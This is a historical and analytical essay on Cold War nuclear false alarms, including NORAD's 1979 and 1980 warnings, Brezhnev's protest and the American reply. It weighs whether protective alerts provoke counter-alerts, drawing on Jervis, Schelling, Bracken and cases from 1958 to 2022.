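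The message gives no sign of secret knowledge. It cites "reports" for the alarm, the error and the failure to inform leaders, and it describes the alert only as putting "appropriate means" on alert. This suggests the press coverage prompted the protest. Soviet intelligence may still have detected the alert, because a government that had intercepted American military traffic would have had good reason to cite the newspapers instead.

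Brezhnev was at least partly right that US leaders did not know about the warning at the time. When Senator Hart visited NORAD that December, he asked why the president and the secretary of defense had not been informed. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the briefers answered that NORAD had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. But the claim that no responsible official knew went too far, because a Threat Assessment Conference includes senior officers.

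Officers already disbelieved the warning, so it was reasonable not to interrupt President Carter. But no political leader had chosen to send the aircraft up. If Moscow had asked during the alarm what the takeoffs meant, Carter would not have known about them.

The Soviet Union could not itself meet the demand for perfection. Podvig reports that in January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, eight months before Brezhnev's message, the Soviet system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. These mistakes closely resemble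 the one at NORAD. It is unclear whether Brezhnev knew of them, but his military did, and it had reason to take such an error seriously.

### Propaganda or real concern

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether Brezhnev meant what he said in his message. In *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President’s Assistant for National Security*, Odom told Brzezinski that it was "not a serious communication" but the start of a propaganda campaign. As evidence he attached comments from TASS, the Soviet state news agency, published on 15 November, which followed the same line as the message. NATO's decision on new missiles for Europe was a month away, and Odom feared that Soviet agents would bring antinuclear groups onto the streets. He wanted a sharp reply before the campaign grew.

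Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the search for hidden motives was not very sensible. In a State Department (1979) memo of 16 November, he asked whether Washington would not be concerned to learn that a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen planes. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also noticed that the procedures did not provide for telling the secretary of state about even an all-out attack.

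The timing and the TASS comments support Odom's view. Soviet leaders wanted to stop the NATO missiles, and a false American warning of nuclear attack was useful to them. Odom treated propaganda and concern as alternatives, but Moscow could have had both motives. The message would not have worked well as propaganda if the danger it described had been absurd.

Some allies also worried for reasons that had little to do with Soviet statements. The Dutch defense ministry had urgently asked the Pentagon for the facts by 14 November, a day before the TASS comments, because it expected questions in parliament. A week later the American embassy in Copenhagen reported a parliamentary query there. Both details come from the cable that briefed the NATO allies, also published as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

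Shulman's question about the dozen planes is the better guide because answering it doesn't require guessing Brezhnev's motives. American officials would fairly obviously have wanted an explanation. Shulman had argued against sending any reply, because there was no reason to "overload the circuits" with another protest. Brzezinski, who disliked soft replies to Moscow, agreed with him on this point, writing "he is right!!" beside the passage in Odom's memo.

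### The American reply

Washington still sent a sharp reply. The Pentagon had drafted a text by 16 November, and its officials thought a version by Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, was much too soft. Some senior State Department officials wanted to consider the Soviet case on its merits and feared that a careless tone would unsettle the allies. Shulman called the proposed text "kindergarten stuff" and offered a milder one, which called the concern understandable and said that the press accounts were incomplete and therefore misleading, and that such errors should not happen.

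Vance approved the harsher version by accident, according to the National Security Archive. He reportedly disliked it but did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December, three weeks after Brezhnev's message, Robert Barry, a mid-level State Department official, delivered the reply to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, the second-ranking diplomat at the Soviet embassy. It called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control." It also said that raising the incident in this way did not serve peace or strategic stability.

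This was a poor answer for a government trying to calm an adversary. It defended American control of nuclear weapons but did not acknowledge that Moscow had any reason to worry about aircraft taking off on a false warning. Brown had been more candid with the president about the mistakes and the need to review launch procedures. A sentence acknowledging both would have given Moscow some reassurance and done little harm, though the Pentagon would probably have seen it as material for the propaganda campaign.

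The Soviet embassy answered on 19 December with an unsigned diplomatic note. The embassy called the American message unsatisfactory, denied any wish for polemics, and said a "profound and natural concern" had prompted Brezhnev to write. NATO had approved the missiles a week earlier. If Moscow had complained only to stop that decision, it now had less reason to keep pressing the complaint in a confidential note. This suggests the concern was real, but the evidence is modest because a government that had just received an insulting reply might have answered anyway.

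### Soviet approaches in June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 became public faster and in more detail. By the weekend after the second one, NZPA-Reuter had reported that bombers had started their engines and that an aircraft had taken off from Hawaii. A Pentagon spokesman said the engines were started because SAC "responds automatically." He presumably meant that this was routine, but a Soviet reader could take it to mean that no one had exercised any judgment.

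TASS claimed that the computer fault had put the world "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, and that the United States might have launched missiles if nobody had caught the error. This was a large exaggeration, because the United States had not come close to deciding to launch.

The State Department expected an official Soviet protest. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) warned the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, that since the invasion of Afghanistan the protest might come at a lower level but in a much sharper tone. He saw no serious risk that such alarms would lead the United States to attack by mistake, because the computer was only a burglar alarm and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate. His staff was asking the Pentagon to inform the department directly of future incidents, apparently because the officials who would have to explain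 an alert to Moscow could not rely on the military to tell them about it.

The approach was milder than he had predicted. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, asked the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Watson, about the two alerts. On 16 June Dobrynin asked Muskie whether he had anything to say in response. According to *U.S.-Soviet Relations*, Shulman's (1980) record of the meeting, Muskie answered that the alerts had come from erroneous computer signals, that such signals could not create a danger of war without human judgment intervening, and that both errors had been quickly caught and corrected. The two men then discussed the ratification of an arms treaty.

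Muskie's answer covered the false signals but left out the alert actions, and Dobrynin seems not to have challenged it. Human judgment had indeed intervened on 3 June, when SAC's controller decided to send the crews to their aircraft. Brezhnev had made much the same point the previous November about the decisions people made after the computer failed.

The two governments had a faster way to explain such an event. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a secret protocol, in force from March 1977, that updated their hotline agreement to cover urgent messages about nuclear incidents.

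### Could Soviet officers have started a chain reaction?

That June, journalists asked the Pentagon whether, in another false alert, Soviet duty officers could see data on the American alert coming into their own warning systems and set off a "chain reaction." An unnamed defense official would not rule it out, and said only that he hoped the Soviets "have the safeguards we do." The National Security Archive notes that Brown did not address the problem in his reports to Carter. Brown, Muskie and Bartholomew all gave reasons why the United States would not launch by mistake, but the journalists had asked about a Soviet mistake.

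Soviet safeguards differed from American ones. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert. In peacetime, its forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until political leaders had sent a preliminary command. Even then, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Planners expected enough missiles to survive a first strike to retaliate, so they were not under pressure to launch before their missiles were destroyed. American bombers starting their engines would therefore have been very unlikely to trigger a Soviet launch.

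A counter-alert would have required much less. Podvig thinks the General Staff could probably raise the readiness of forces and command centers before anyone sent the preliminary command. Soviet planners expected to have time to do this because they thought a nuclear war would grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also describes Soviet forces going on high alert in response to a crisis. These plans gave the Soviet Union a reason to react during a confrontation, even though they made it slow to react on an ordinary night.

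In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order for combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one of them, at division level, put its unit on alert. The others recognized the order as a mistake. If Soviet officers could disregard an alert order from their own side in quiet times, they would probably have discounted a faint sign of an American alert. But one unit did obey, and more might have if they had been expecting a war.

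The lack of a documented counter-alert in 1979 and 1980 is only weak evidence of safety. If each of the four alarms in which aircraft moved or started engines had independently had a one-in-five chance of provoking a counter-alert, there would still have been about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that none did. If the chance had been one in two, that figure would have been about 6 percent. The record therefore counts against counter-alerts having been more likely than not, but it is compatible with a one-in-five risk, which would be unacceptably high with nuclear weapons.

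Even this calculation holds only if Moscow detected all four alerts in time and a counter-alert would have left public evidence. An alert that Soviet commanders never noticed is no evidence of how they would have responded to it. The released American files might also omit a counter-alert, because government reviewers cut long passages from Brown's memos to Carter.

The political setting was also favorable. In Vance's report to Carter on 13 November, Brezhnev's message was the last of six items, after the hostages in Iran, the talks on Rhodesia and medical teams for Nicaragua. Relations were much worse by June, but Dobrynin told Muskie about his vacation plans when they met. None of the four alerts came while Soviet forces were already preparing for a clash with American forces.

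## How can a protective move look like preparation for attack?

Soviet diplomats had made Brezhnev's complaint before. In April 1958 the American news agency United Press reported that SAC had several times launched bombers on retaliatory missions because Arctic radars had picked up meteorites or, apparently, birds. Under a procedure called fail-safe, the bombers took off on an early warning, flew to a preset point and continued to their targets only if they then received a special order.

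Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet foreign minister, told journalists to imagine that Soviet bombers happened to take off while such a flight was on its way. *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, Wilson's (2019) history of the idea of nuclear stability, quotes him as saying that the two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic and "draw the natural conclusion that an enemy attack had indeed taken place."

In that scenario, each side would seem to have confirmation of an attack. Officers who had doubted a few radar blips would have reports of real enemy bombers from a separate source. Those bombers would be in the air only because the other side had taken a precaution too.

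### The complaint of 1958

On 18 April the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council for urgent measures to stop American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons from flying toward its borders. According to the UN's summary of the debate, the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, answered that the flights were "legitimate self-defence." He argued that the United States had to take every step necessary to avoid being overwhelmed until international arrangements removed the fear of surprise attack.

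The United States then proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic. On 2 May ten of the Council's eleven members voted for it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Only the Soviet Union voted for its own draft, which called on the United States to stop the flights. In the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1958), Lodge says the Soviet complaint looked like an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack." Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, called the inspection plan propaganda meant to distract the world from the flights.

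Both men could have been right about the bombers, which were easy to destroy on the ground but looked like an attack when they flew north on a false warning.

Both sides produced plenty of propaganda. In its confidential study *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the US agency that monitored foreign radio, counted 249 Soviet broadcast commentaries on the flights in the two weeks after Gromyko protested, only 15 of them for Soviet listeners. By late May the campaign had almost stopped. On the American side, Walmsley wrote a State Department paper on how to handle the debate, *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, which listed as one advantage of an American resolution that it would "dramatize Soviet intransigence."

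Lodge told the Council that the veto proved the Soviet Union did not believe its own argument. The veto didn't prove that, because a government can fear bombers and also fear that foreign inspectors will help an enemy find its bases.

The best evidence that the danger was real is what American leaders said in private. The Soviets had protested that a US military aircraft crossed their Far Eastern border on 2 March. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the incident quotes a record of President Eisenhower's reaction five days later. His military advisers had stressed the need to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving toward the United States. Eisenhower thought the Soviets "might have the same attitude" and might mistake an overflight for the start of a nuclear war. He was talking about a single aircraft, six weeks before the complaint about bombers, but his reasoning applies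 even more strongly to a bomber fleet.

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the same problem in the bomber flights. When SAC's commander explained fail-safe to the National Security Council that April, Dulles asked whether the Soviets might launch their own weapons if they couldn't tell whether the flights were a real attack (quoted in Wilson). Neither Dulles nor Eisenhower was trying to make the US Air Force look bad, so their worry counts for more than Gromyko's.

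### Steps that attackers and defenders share

A government that planned a nuclear strike would expect retaliation, so before its missiles landed, it would want its remaining bombers off their bases and its leaders in bunkers or in the air. A government that feared a strike would want the same things, because it too would be preparing for enemy missiles. Redesigning the checklists therefore could not completely remove the resemblance.

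Foreign observers cannot see some of the details that distinguish a protective move from preparation for attack. In November 1979, the president's airborne command post took off without the president. His absence suggested that the United States was not about to start a war, but a foreign observer tracking the flight could not have known about it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Jervis assumed that governments cannot be certain of each other's intentions and that no higher authority can protect them if they guess wrong. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking has an advantage over defending and defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones, and that it nearly disappears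 when both conditions are reversed.

Bombers on ground alert come close to Jervis's worst case because they are easy to destroy on the runway, and starting their engines looks the same whether the crews intend to escape an attack or launch one. A missile submarine hidden at sea poses much less of this problem, since it can survive an attack on its home port without doing anything an adversary would notice.

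A government's explanation of its alert may not reassure an adversary. Jervis's earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to a state's actual capabilities or intentions, so it seems hard to fake. The American assurance to Moscow in December 1979 that US forces were under "reliable control" was a signal, and a government about to attack would have given the same assurance.

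The most convincing evidence that a country is not about to attack is its own vulnerability. A country planning an attack could not risk leaving its bombers parked and its president in plain view. But a commander who believes missiles may be ten minutes away will not want to stay that exposed, and the precautions that reduce the exposure also remove the evidence of peaceful intent.

Governments also tend to overestimate how obvious their good intentions are. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders who know they are peaceful often assume the other side knows it too, so they interpret its alarm as pretense or a sign of hostility. Lodge's 1958 speech is a good example. Eisenhower avoided the mistake by asking what his own advisers would recommend if the planes were Soviet.

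### How much should one alert change an observer's mind?

Whether a protective move looks like preparation for attack depends heavily on what the observer already believed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a visible alert precedes 90 percent of attacks and occurs on 2 percent of days without an attack. An alert is then 45 times as likely on a day of attack as on any other day.

Suppose that in quiet times the observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on any given day. Out of 100,000 such days, 100 would bring an attack, and alerts would precede 90 of those attacks. The other 99,900 days would bring about 2,000 alerts with no attack. Only 90 of roughly 2,090 alerts would precede an attack, so seeing one should raise the observer's estimate to about 4 percent.

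Now suppose a crisis has raised the starting estimate to 1 in 20. Out of 100,000 such days, 5,000 would bring an attack, and there would be alerts on 4,500 of those. The other 95,000 days would bring 1,900 alerts. The same alert now raises the estimate to about 70 percent. The evidence is as strong as before, but the observer already thought an attack was more likely.

The 70 percent figure is probably too high, though, because it assumes that the rate of innocent alerts stays at 2 percent in a crisis. A peaceful government is also frightened in a crisis and will take more precautions. If it went on alert on 30 percent of the crisis days on which it planned no attack, there would be 28,500 innocent alerts against the same 4,500 real ones, and the estimated chance of an attack after an alert would be about 14 percent. An attacker counting on surprise might also hide its preparations. If visible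 alerts preceded only half of all attacks, the estimate would fall to 8 percent.

An observer who ends up at 70 percent has repeated Lodge's mistake of forgetting that the other side might be afraid. It is uncertain whether officers with a few minutes to decide would remember this. Even the corrected figure of 14 percent is nearly three times the estimate before the alert.

### Schelling on the fear of being attacked first

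The American economist Thomas Schelling had just begun to study surprise attack when Gromyko made his speech. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he examined the common intuition that a small chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect as each side adds its fear of what the other fears. In his example, an armed householder and an armed burglar meet at night. Each would prefer that nobody fire, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

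Schelling found that the intuition fails for players who calculate. Schelling (1980) explains why with a simple game in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960 that includes the paper. Each side gets 1 from peace, *h* from a successful surprise attack, −*h* from being surprised, and 0 if both attack at once.

Suppose one side believes the other will attack with probability *P*. If peace is worth 1, a surprise attack is worth *h*, and being surprised is worth −*h*, then waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. In Schelling's main example *h* is 0.5, so the limit is 50 percent. If *h* were 0.9, the limit would be only 10 percent.

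Fear does not escalate if the chance of an irrational attack is below the limit. A 20 percent chance that each player will attack irrationally makes the game worse for both, but it gives neither a reason to strike, and each can see that the other has no reason either. Both attack at once if the chance is above the limit. In either case, further fears about what the other side thinks one thinks make no difference.

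If fright makes each of two people more likely to shoot, and each can see that the other is frightened, they make each other more nervous and the probability of shooting rises. Schelling was not satisfied with an explanation that relied on nerves, so he looked for a way rational governments could end up doing the same thing.

A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. At a given level of spending, reducing the first kind of error generally increases the second. A government that comes to expect an attack will sensibly require less evidence before it reacts, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other government sees that it is in more danger and requires less evidence too. Depending on how sharply each government adjusts, this process either settles down or keeps escalating, even though both are behaving reasonably.

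The model assumes that each side can observe how reliable the other's warning system is and how readily it raises an alarm. It also assumes that each side takes the other's behavior as given, without noticing that the other is reacting to it. The first assumption greatly overestimates what intelligence services could observe in 1980. The second is more plausible, given how the Pentagon answered Brezhnev.

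A more serious difference between Schelling's model and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 is that a false alarm in the model causes an attack, while the one on 3 June 1980 only led crews to start their engines. Schelling's argument shows how fear can make people act on weaker evidence, but it cannot by itself show that starting engines on weak evidence leads to war.

### When one alert draws another

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken, a scholar of military command systems, described how alerts themselves could lead to escalation. He argued that American and Soviet forces had become so closely connected by the sensors and intelligence networks they used to watch each other that they behaved in some respects like one system. If one side raised its readiness, the other would detect this and respond with its own alert, which the first side would detect in turn. Bracken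 compared the danger to the mobilizations of 1914, when each army's preparations gave the next army a reason to hurry.

The result would be inadvertent escalation, in which acts not intended as escalation worsen a crisis. In Bracken's account, this can happen even if nobody wants a war or expects to gain from one, but each side must notice the other's steps quickly and answer them more or less by routine. SAC's standing instruction to act on any indication made the American response largely routine. The evidence from 1979 and 1980 suggests that the Soviet side did not notice American steps quickly.

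The expected number of steps in an escalation depends heavily on how strongly each side responds to the other. If each visible step prompts, on average, *r* further steps from the other side, the first step leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on. The expected total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1.

| Average responses per step (*r*) | Expected total number of steps |
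|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Unbounded |

This formula is the multiplier from Keynesian economics, where *r* is the share of each extra dollar that people spend again. Wilson argues that this is no coincidence, because Schelling had trained as a Keynesian and built his model of surprise attack with the same techniques. Wilson warns that strategists came to treat the stability of deterrence as a fact about the world, when it had begun as a feature of the model Schelling chose. The same caution applies to the loop, because nobody has measured *r*, and it would not stay constant from one hour of a crisis to the next.

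In practice the total is finite, because forces run out of steps to take. "Unbounded" means the exchange could continue until both sides were fully ready for war. Bracken worried about full readiness on both sides partly because neither superpower had experience managing it.

If the number of responses to each step varies at random around an average of 0.8 (a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for such counts), about 45 percent of first steps would draw no response. A government could take several precautions without serious consequences and conclude that they were harmless, even though such steps occasionally set off a long chain of responses.

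The chain of reactions dies out as long as the product of the two sides' average response rates is below 1. Suppose one side takes an average of 1.5 steps for each of its adversary's, while the adversary takes only 0.2 in return. The product is 0.3, and a first step by the more reactive side would lead to an expected total of about 1.7 steps, including the first. One calm government can therefore keep the exchange short, which makes the slow Soviet launch procedures of the time look more valuable than they would if considered alone.

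The updating example suggests that *r* in the loop depends on how likely the observer thinks an attack is. An observer whose estimate rises from 0.1 to 4 percent may do nothing. One whose estimate rises to 14 percent will probably do something, and one at 70 percent will do a great deal. *r* should therefore be lowest in quiet times, which supply most of the evidence, and highest in a crisis.

### Why the loop might not start

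An adversary cannot respond to a step it does not notice. If it detects one step in five and answers each of those with two of its own, *r* is 0.4 and the expected total number of steps is about 1.7. But intelligence services watch more closely in a crisis. If they detected two steps in five, *r* would be 0.8 and the expected total would be 5, even though the response to each detected step had not changed.

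Detecting a protective move late is more dangerous than not detecting it at all. If Soviet intelligence had realized an hour late that an American command aircraft had left Hawaii, and Soviet forces had then raised their readiness, SAC's crews would already have shut down their engines. American officers would have seen a Soviet alert with no apparent cause.

Observers also know that armed forces practice, as SAC's crews often did. If innocent alerts occurred on 10 percent of days instead of 2 percent, an alert in the crisis example would raise the estimated chance of attack to 32 percent instead of 70 percent. But an attacker could then disguise a real attack as an exercise.

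Announcing protective flights may not stop the other side from objecting to them. In November 1957, the commander of the US Strategic Air Command announced that bombers carrying nuclear weapons were constantly in the air. More than ten years later, after the crash in Greenland, the Soviet Government still complained of the "dangerous and even aggressive nature" of such flights, especially near its borders. By then there had been two accidents, which may have prompted the objection, so this complaint is poor evidence that Moscow still mistook patrols for attacks.

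Knowing about false alarms helps an observer in the same way. In *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, Herter reports that Eisenhower was upset that press releases, apparently approved by the Defense Department, had led to the Soviet protest. Eisenhower telephoned the department to complain. The publicity was embarrassing, but it may have made the flights less dangerous, because a Soviet officer who had read that SAC launched bombers on false warnings would have had an innocent explanation the next time bombers appeared.

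Readiness can also calm an adversary, which is the strongest objection to the simple view that protective moves look threatening. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) responded to the charge that keeping bombers in the air was provocative. He argued that the Soviets could assume the Americans would attack mainly out of fear of a Soviet attack. If the Americans were confident that enough of their bombers would survive, they would be less likely to strike in a panic, and the Soviets would have less reason to fear an American attack.

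Readiness also reduces what an attacker can gain. In Schelling's game, a player may even benefit from paying for the other side's alarm system, because once surprise is unlikely to work, neither player has much reason to attempt it. In the dangerous version of the game, surprise is worth 0.9 and an observer should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 10 percent likely. If the other side's alert cuts the observer's own chance of achieving surprise to one half, that threshold rises to about 38 percent.

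An alert therefore raises both the observer's estimate of attack and the threshold that estimate must reach before striking first makes sense. In the crisis example, an observer who remembered that frightened governments also take precautions would raise its estimate from 5 to 14 percent, well below the new threshold of 38 percent, so the alert would have made a first strike less attractive on balance. An observer who forgot this would raise it to 70 percent, and the alert would have made war more likely. Only the record of real crises can show which of these observers governments resemble.

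The calming effect is clearest for forces that are always protected, such as a submarine on patrol or a bomber on a routine flight. SAC's engine start in June 1980 left the bombers on the runway, where they were still easy to destroy. The crews would have had to take off to get the full protective effect, and that would have been far more alarming to watch.

Standing down can be dangerous too. Schelling pointed out that if both sides went on extraordinary alert, each could deter the other while the alert lasted, but each would also be well placed to attack if the other stood down first. He wanted the two governments to work out in advance how to stand down together, because neither could safely do so alone. While both stayed on alert, false alarms would be most likely to occur and most likely to be believed.

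## Have alerts set off counter-alerts in other crises?

The clearest counter-alert on record came in November 1983, when Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed their aircraft around the time of a NATO exercise. In most other cases, one side raised its readiness and the other did little or nothing in response, as far as anyone knows. The table lists the main cases, including some where forces acted on a false warning and some where a government wanted its alert to be noticed.

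| Date | What led to the first step | What the other side could see | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | SAC lost contact with its warning radars | Bombers moving to runways for some minutes | None |
| October 1962 | Soviet missiles in Cuba | Dispersed bombers, uncoded radio | Soviet readiness had already risen |
| October 1962 | Wrong alarm at Volk Field, Wisconsin | Almost nothing | None |
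| October 1969 | Nixon's wish to frighten Moscow and Hanoi | Unusual bomber activity | None |
| October 1973 | Soviet threat to intervene in the Middle East | A worldwide US alert | Soviet leaders decided not to answer |
| November 1983 | NATO's Able Archer exercise | Exercise messages and simulated alerts | Soviet air units armed aircraft |
| January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Uncertain | None |
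| March 2022 | Indian missile fired by accident | Uncertain | None |

### False alarms in 1961 and 1962

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, lights on a board at SAC's headquarters showed that something was wrong with the radars that watched for missiles over the Arctic. Officers tried to telephone the air defense headquarters in Colorado, but the lines were dead. An attacker might well have started by destroying the radars, so General Power ordered every bomber on alert to the runway. Contact returned after about four minutes, but SAC let the bombers keep moving, and twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of its bomber force was waiting to take off. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) gave the first public account of the incident.

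The backup lines all ran through one point, where they had failed together. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* blames an overheated motor at a relay station, while Disaster-Wise (2014) blames a telephone technician. In 1962 the Pentagon refused to publish the exact cause. The crew of a B-52 on airborne alert near Greenland reached the radar station there by radio and confirmed to SAC that there was no attack.

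This went further than the alarms of June 1980, when no bombers taxied, and it happened during the Berlin crisis. Even so, there is no record of a Soviet reaction. SAC kept the alarm secret for four months, and Soviet intelligence would have had only minutes to notice it. Soviet forces could not have responded as quickly as American forces anyway. Podvig writes that Soviet bombers and early missiles were kept without nuclear warheads, which special units stored until the high command released them. The lack of a recorded reaction is therefore weak evidence of how a faster force would have behaved.

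According to Fryklund, SAC's officers were pleased because they had not been sure that half the force could be ready within 15 minutes. The false alarm had served as a successful drill, which gave SAC little reason to change the rule behind it.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at the air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence. The intruder alarm went out to airfields across the region, but at Volk Field faulty wiring set off the attack alarm instead. Pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors and started their engines, according to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*. In the usual telling, someone drove out to the runway and stopped them. In most versions the intruder was a bear, though Beach (2014) doubts this and mentions a rumor that it was a person arriving late.

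Moscow could have seen almost none of this, so Volk Field doesn't test whether alerts draw counter-alerts. It is better evidence that an alert makes false alarms more dangerous for the side on alert. The crisis had put guards on the lookout for saboteurs and had put nuclear weapons within pilots' reach. Each interceptor carried only a pilot, and Sagan said in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that only the pilot's determination and training kept the weapon from being used.

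### The Norwegian rocket and two later scares

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched there before, and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had for the first time used his "black suitcase", the terminal that connects a Russian leader with the military command.

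Accounts of the Russian alert vary widely. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares many of them. The journalist David Hoffman described a heightened alert throughout Russia's strategic forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning went automatically to the top, including Yeltsin's suitcase, and that officers lowered the alert within minutes, reportedly before it reached the launch crews. Podvig thinks the warning probably got no further than the command center of the early-warning army, and finds it plausible that officials staged the suitcase scene for Yeltsin a day later.

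Podvig's version is the most convincing. He found no knowledgeable and disinterested source who confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and several people had reasons to exaggerate the event. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power, and the warning forces were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. Even if Yeltsin did hold the conference, standard procedure would have allowed him at most to issue the preliminary command that makes a later launch order possible, and nobody claims that he issued it.

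According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". He had left the CIA two weeks before the launch, so his account was not firsthand. No American counter-alert is known, and one would have been surprising because relations were calm and the Russian alarm lasted minutes.

A more recent false sign of attack involved two nuclear-armed neighbors. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which came down near the town of Mian Channu in Pakistan. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists wrote that Pakistan's air force reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire back, but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. India publicly admitted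 the accident two days later. There are no reports that it answered Pakistan's alert with one of its own, and its officers are said to have shut down other missile systems to prevent a second launch. The evidence is mostly press reports based on unnamed officials, so the account of the readied missile calls for some caution.

That November, Poland raised the readiness of some of its units after a missile killed two people in the village of Przewodów. At first it looked like a Russian strike, but by the next day NATO thought the likely cause was a stray Ukrainian air defense missile. No Russian counter-alert is known in this case either.

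### Alerts meant to be noticed

The Soviet Union may have failed to respond to American false alarms simply because it did not notice them in time. Deliberate alerts are more likely to be noticed, since a government that raises its readiness to send a message wants the other side to see it. The United States did this often in the early Cold War. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes American leaders as putting forces on alert almost routinely, ostensibly to deter adversaries or support diplomacy.

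Since 1959 the Pentagon has ranked military readiness by Defense Condition, or DEFCON, with a lower number meaning higher readiness. It first raised readiness worldwide in May 1960, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates called this "prudent", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, compared this alert with those of 1962 and 1973, and warned that leaders had less control over what their forces did on alert than they thought. In 1960 Gates had wanted a quiet precaution, but the order that reached the forces produced an alert that the public noticed at once.

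In October 1962, American forces gave Soviet intelligence plenty to notice. On the morning of 24 October, as the naval blockade of Cuba began, Power moved SAC to DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with Armageddon*, calls this the only time American forces have reached that level. SAC dispersed bombers to civilian airports and put more in the air with nuclear weapons, and Power addressed his commanders over an uncoded radio channel.

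President Kennedy gave his speech about the missiles on 22 October, and the United States first raised its readiness the same day. The next day, the Soviet government announced that it was raising the readiness of its own forces and keeping soldiers who were due to leave the rocket, air defense and submarine forces. The American move to DEFCON 2 came a day later. The United States had timed this to the start of the blockade, so it was not a response to the Soviet announcement, although the sequence resembles the loop that Bracken described. Moscow had a blockade and a possible invasion of Cuba to respond to, as well as the American alert, and we cannot tell from the dates alone which of these prompted its announcement. American intelligence detected no large redeployment of Soviet forces, and the separate storage of many Soviet warheads made a quick nuclear counter-alert difficult.

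Nixon's alert of October 1969 was a clearer test of whether one alert sets off another, because no public crisis accompanied it. According to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, he wanted Moscow and Hanoi to believe that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. He kept the alert secret from the American public but intended the Soviet Union to notice it. The released records show neither a Soviet counter-alert nor the concessions on Vietnam that he hoped for. Moscow may have missed the signal or taken it for a bluff. It was also in a border conflict with China, which gave it a different reason to worry about unusual bomber flights. Still, the lack of a recorded counter-alert is mildly reassuring about the risk of escalation.

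The alert of October 1973 is the best evidence that a government can see an alert, understand it and choose not to respond with one of its own. Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert, and on 24 October Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone in the Middle East. The United States went to DEFCON 3 worldwide that night. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the aim was to discourage the Soviet Union from joining the war. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the war, later recalled that some members wanted to mobilize in reply, but that Brezhnev suggested not responding at all and the others agreed.

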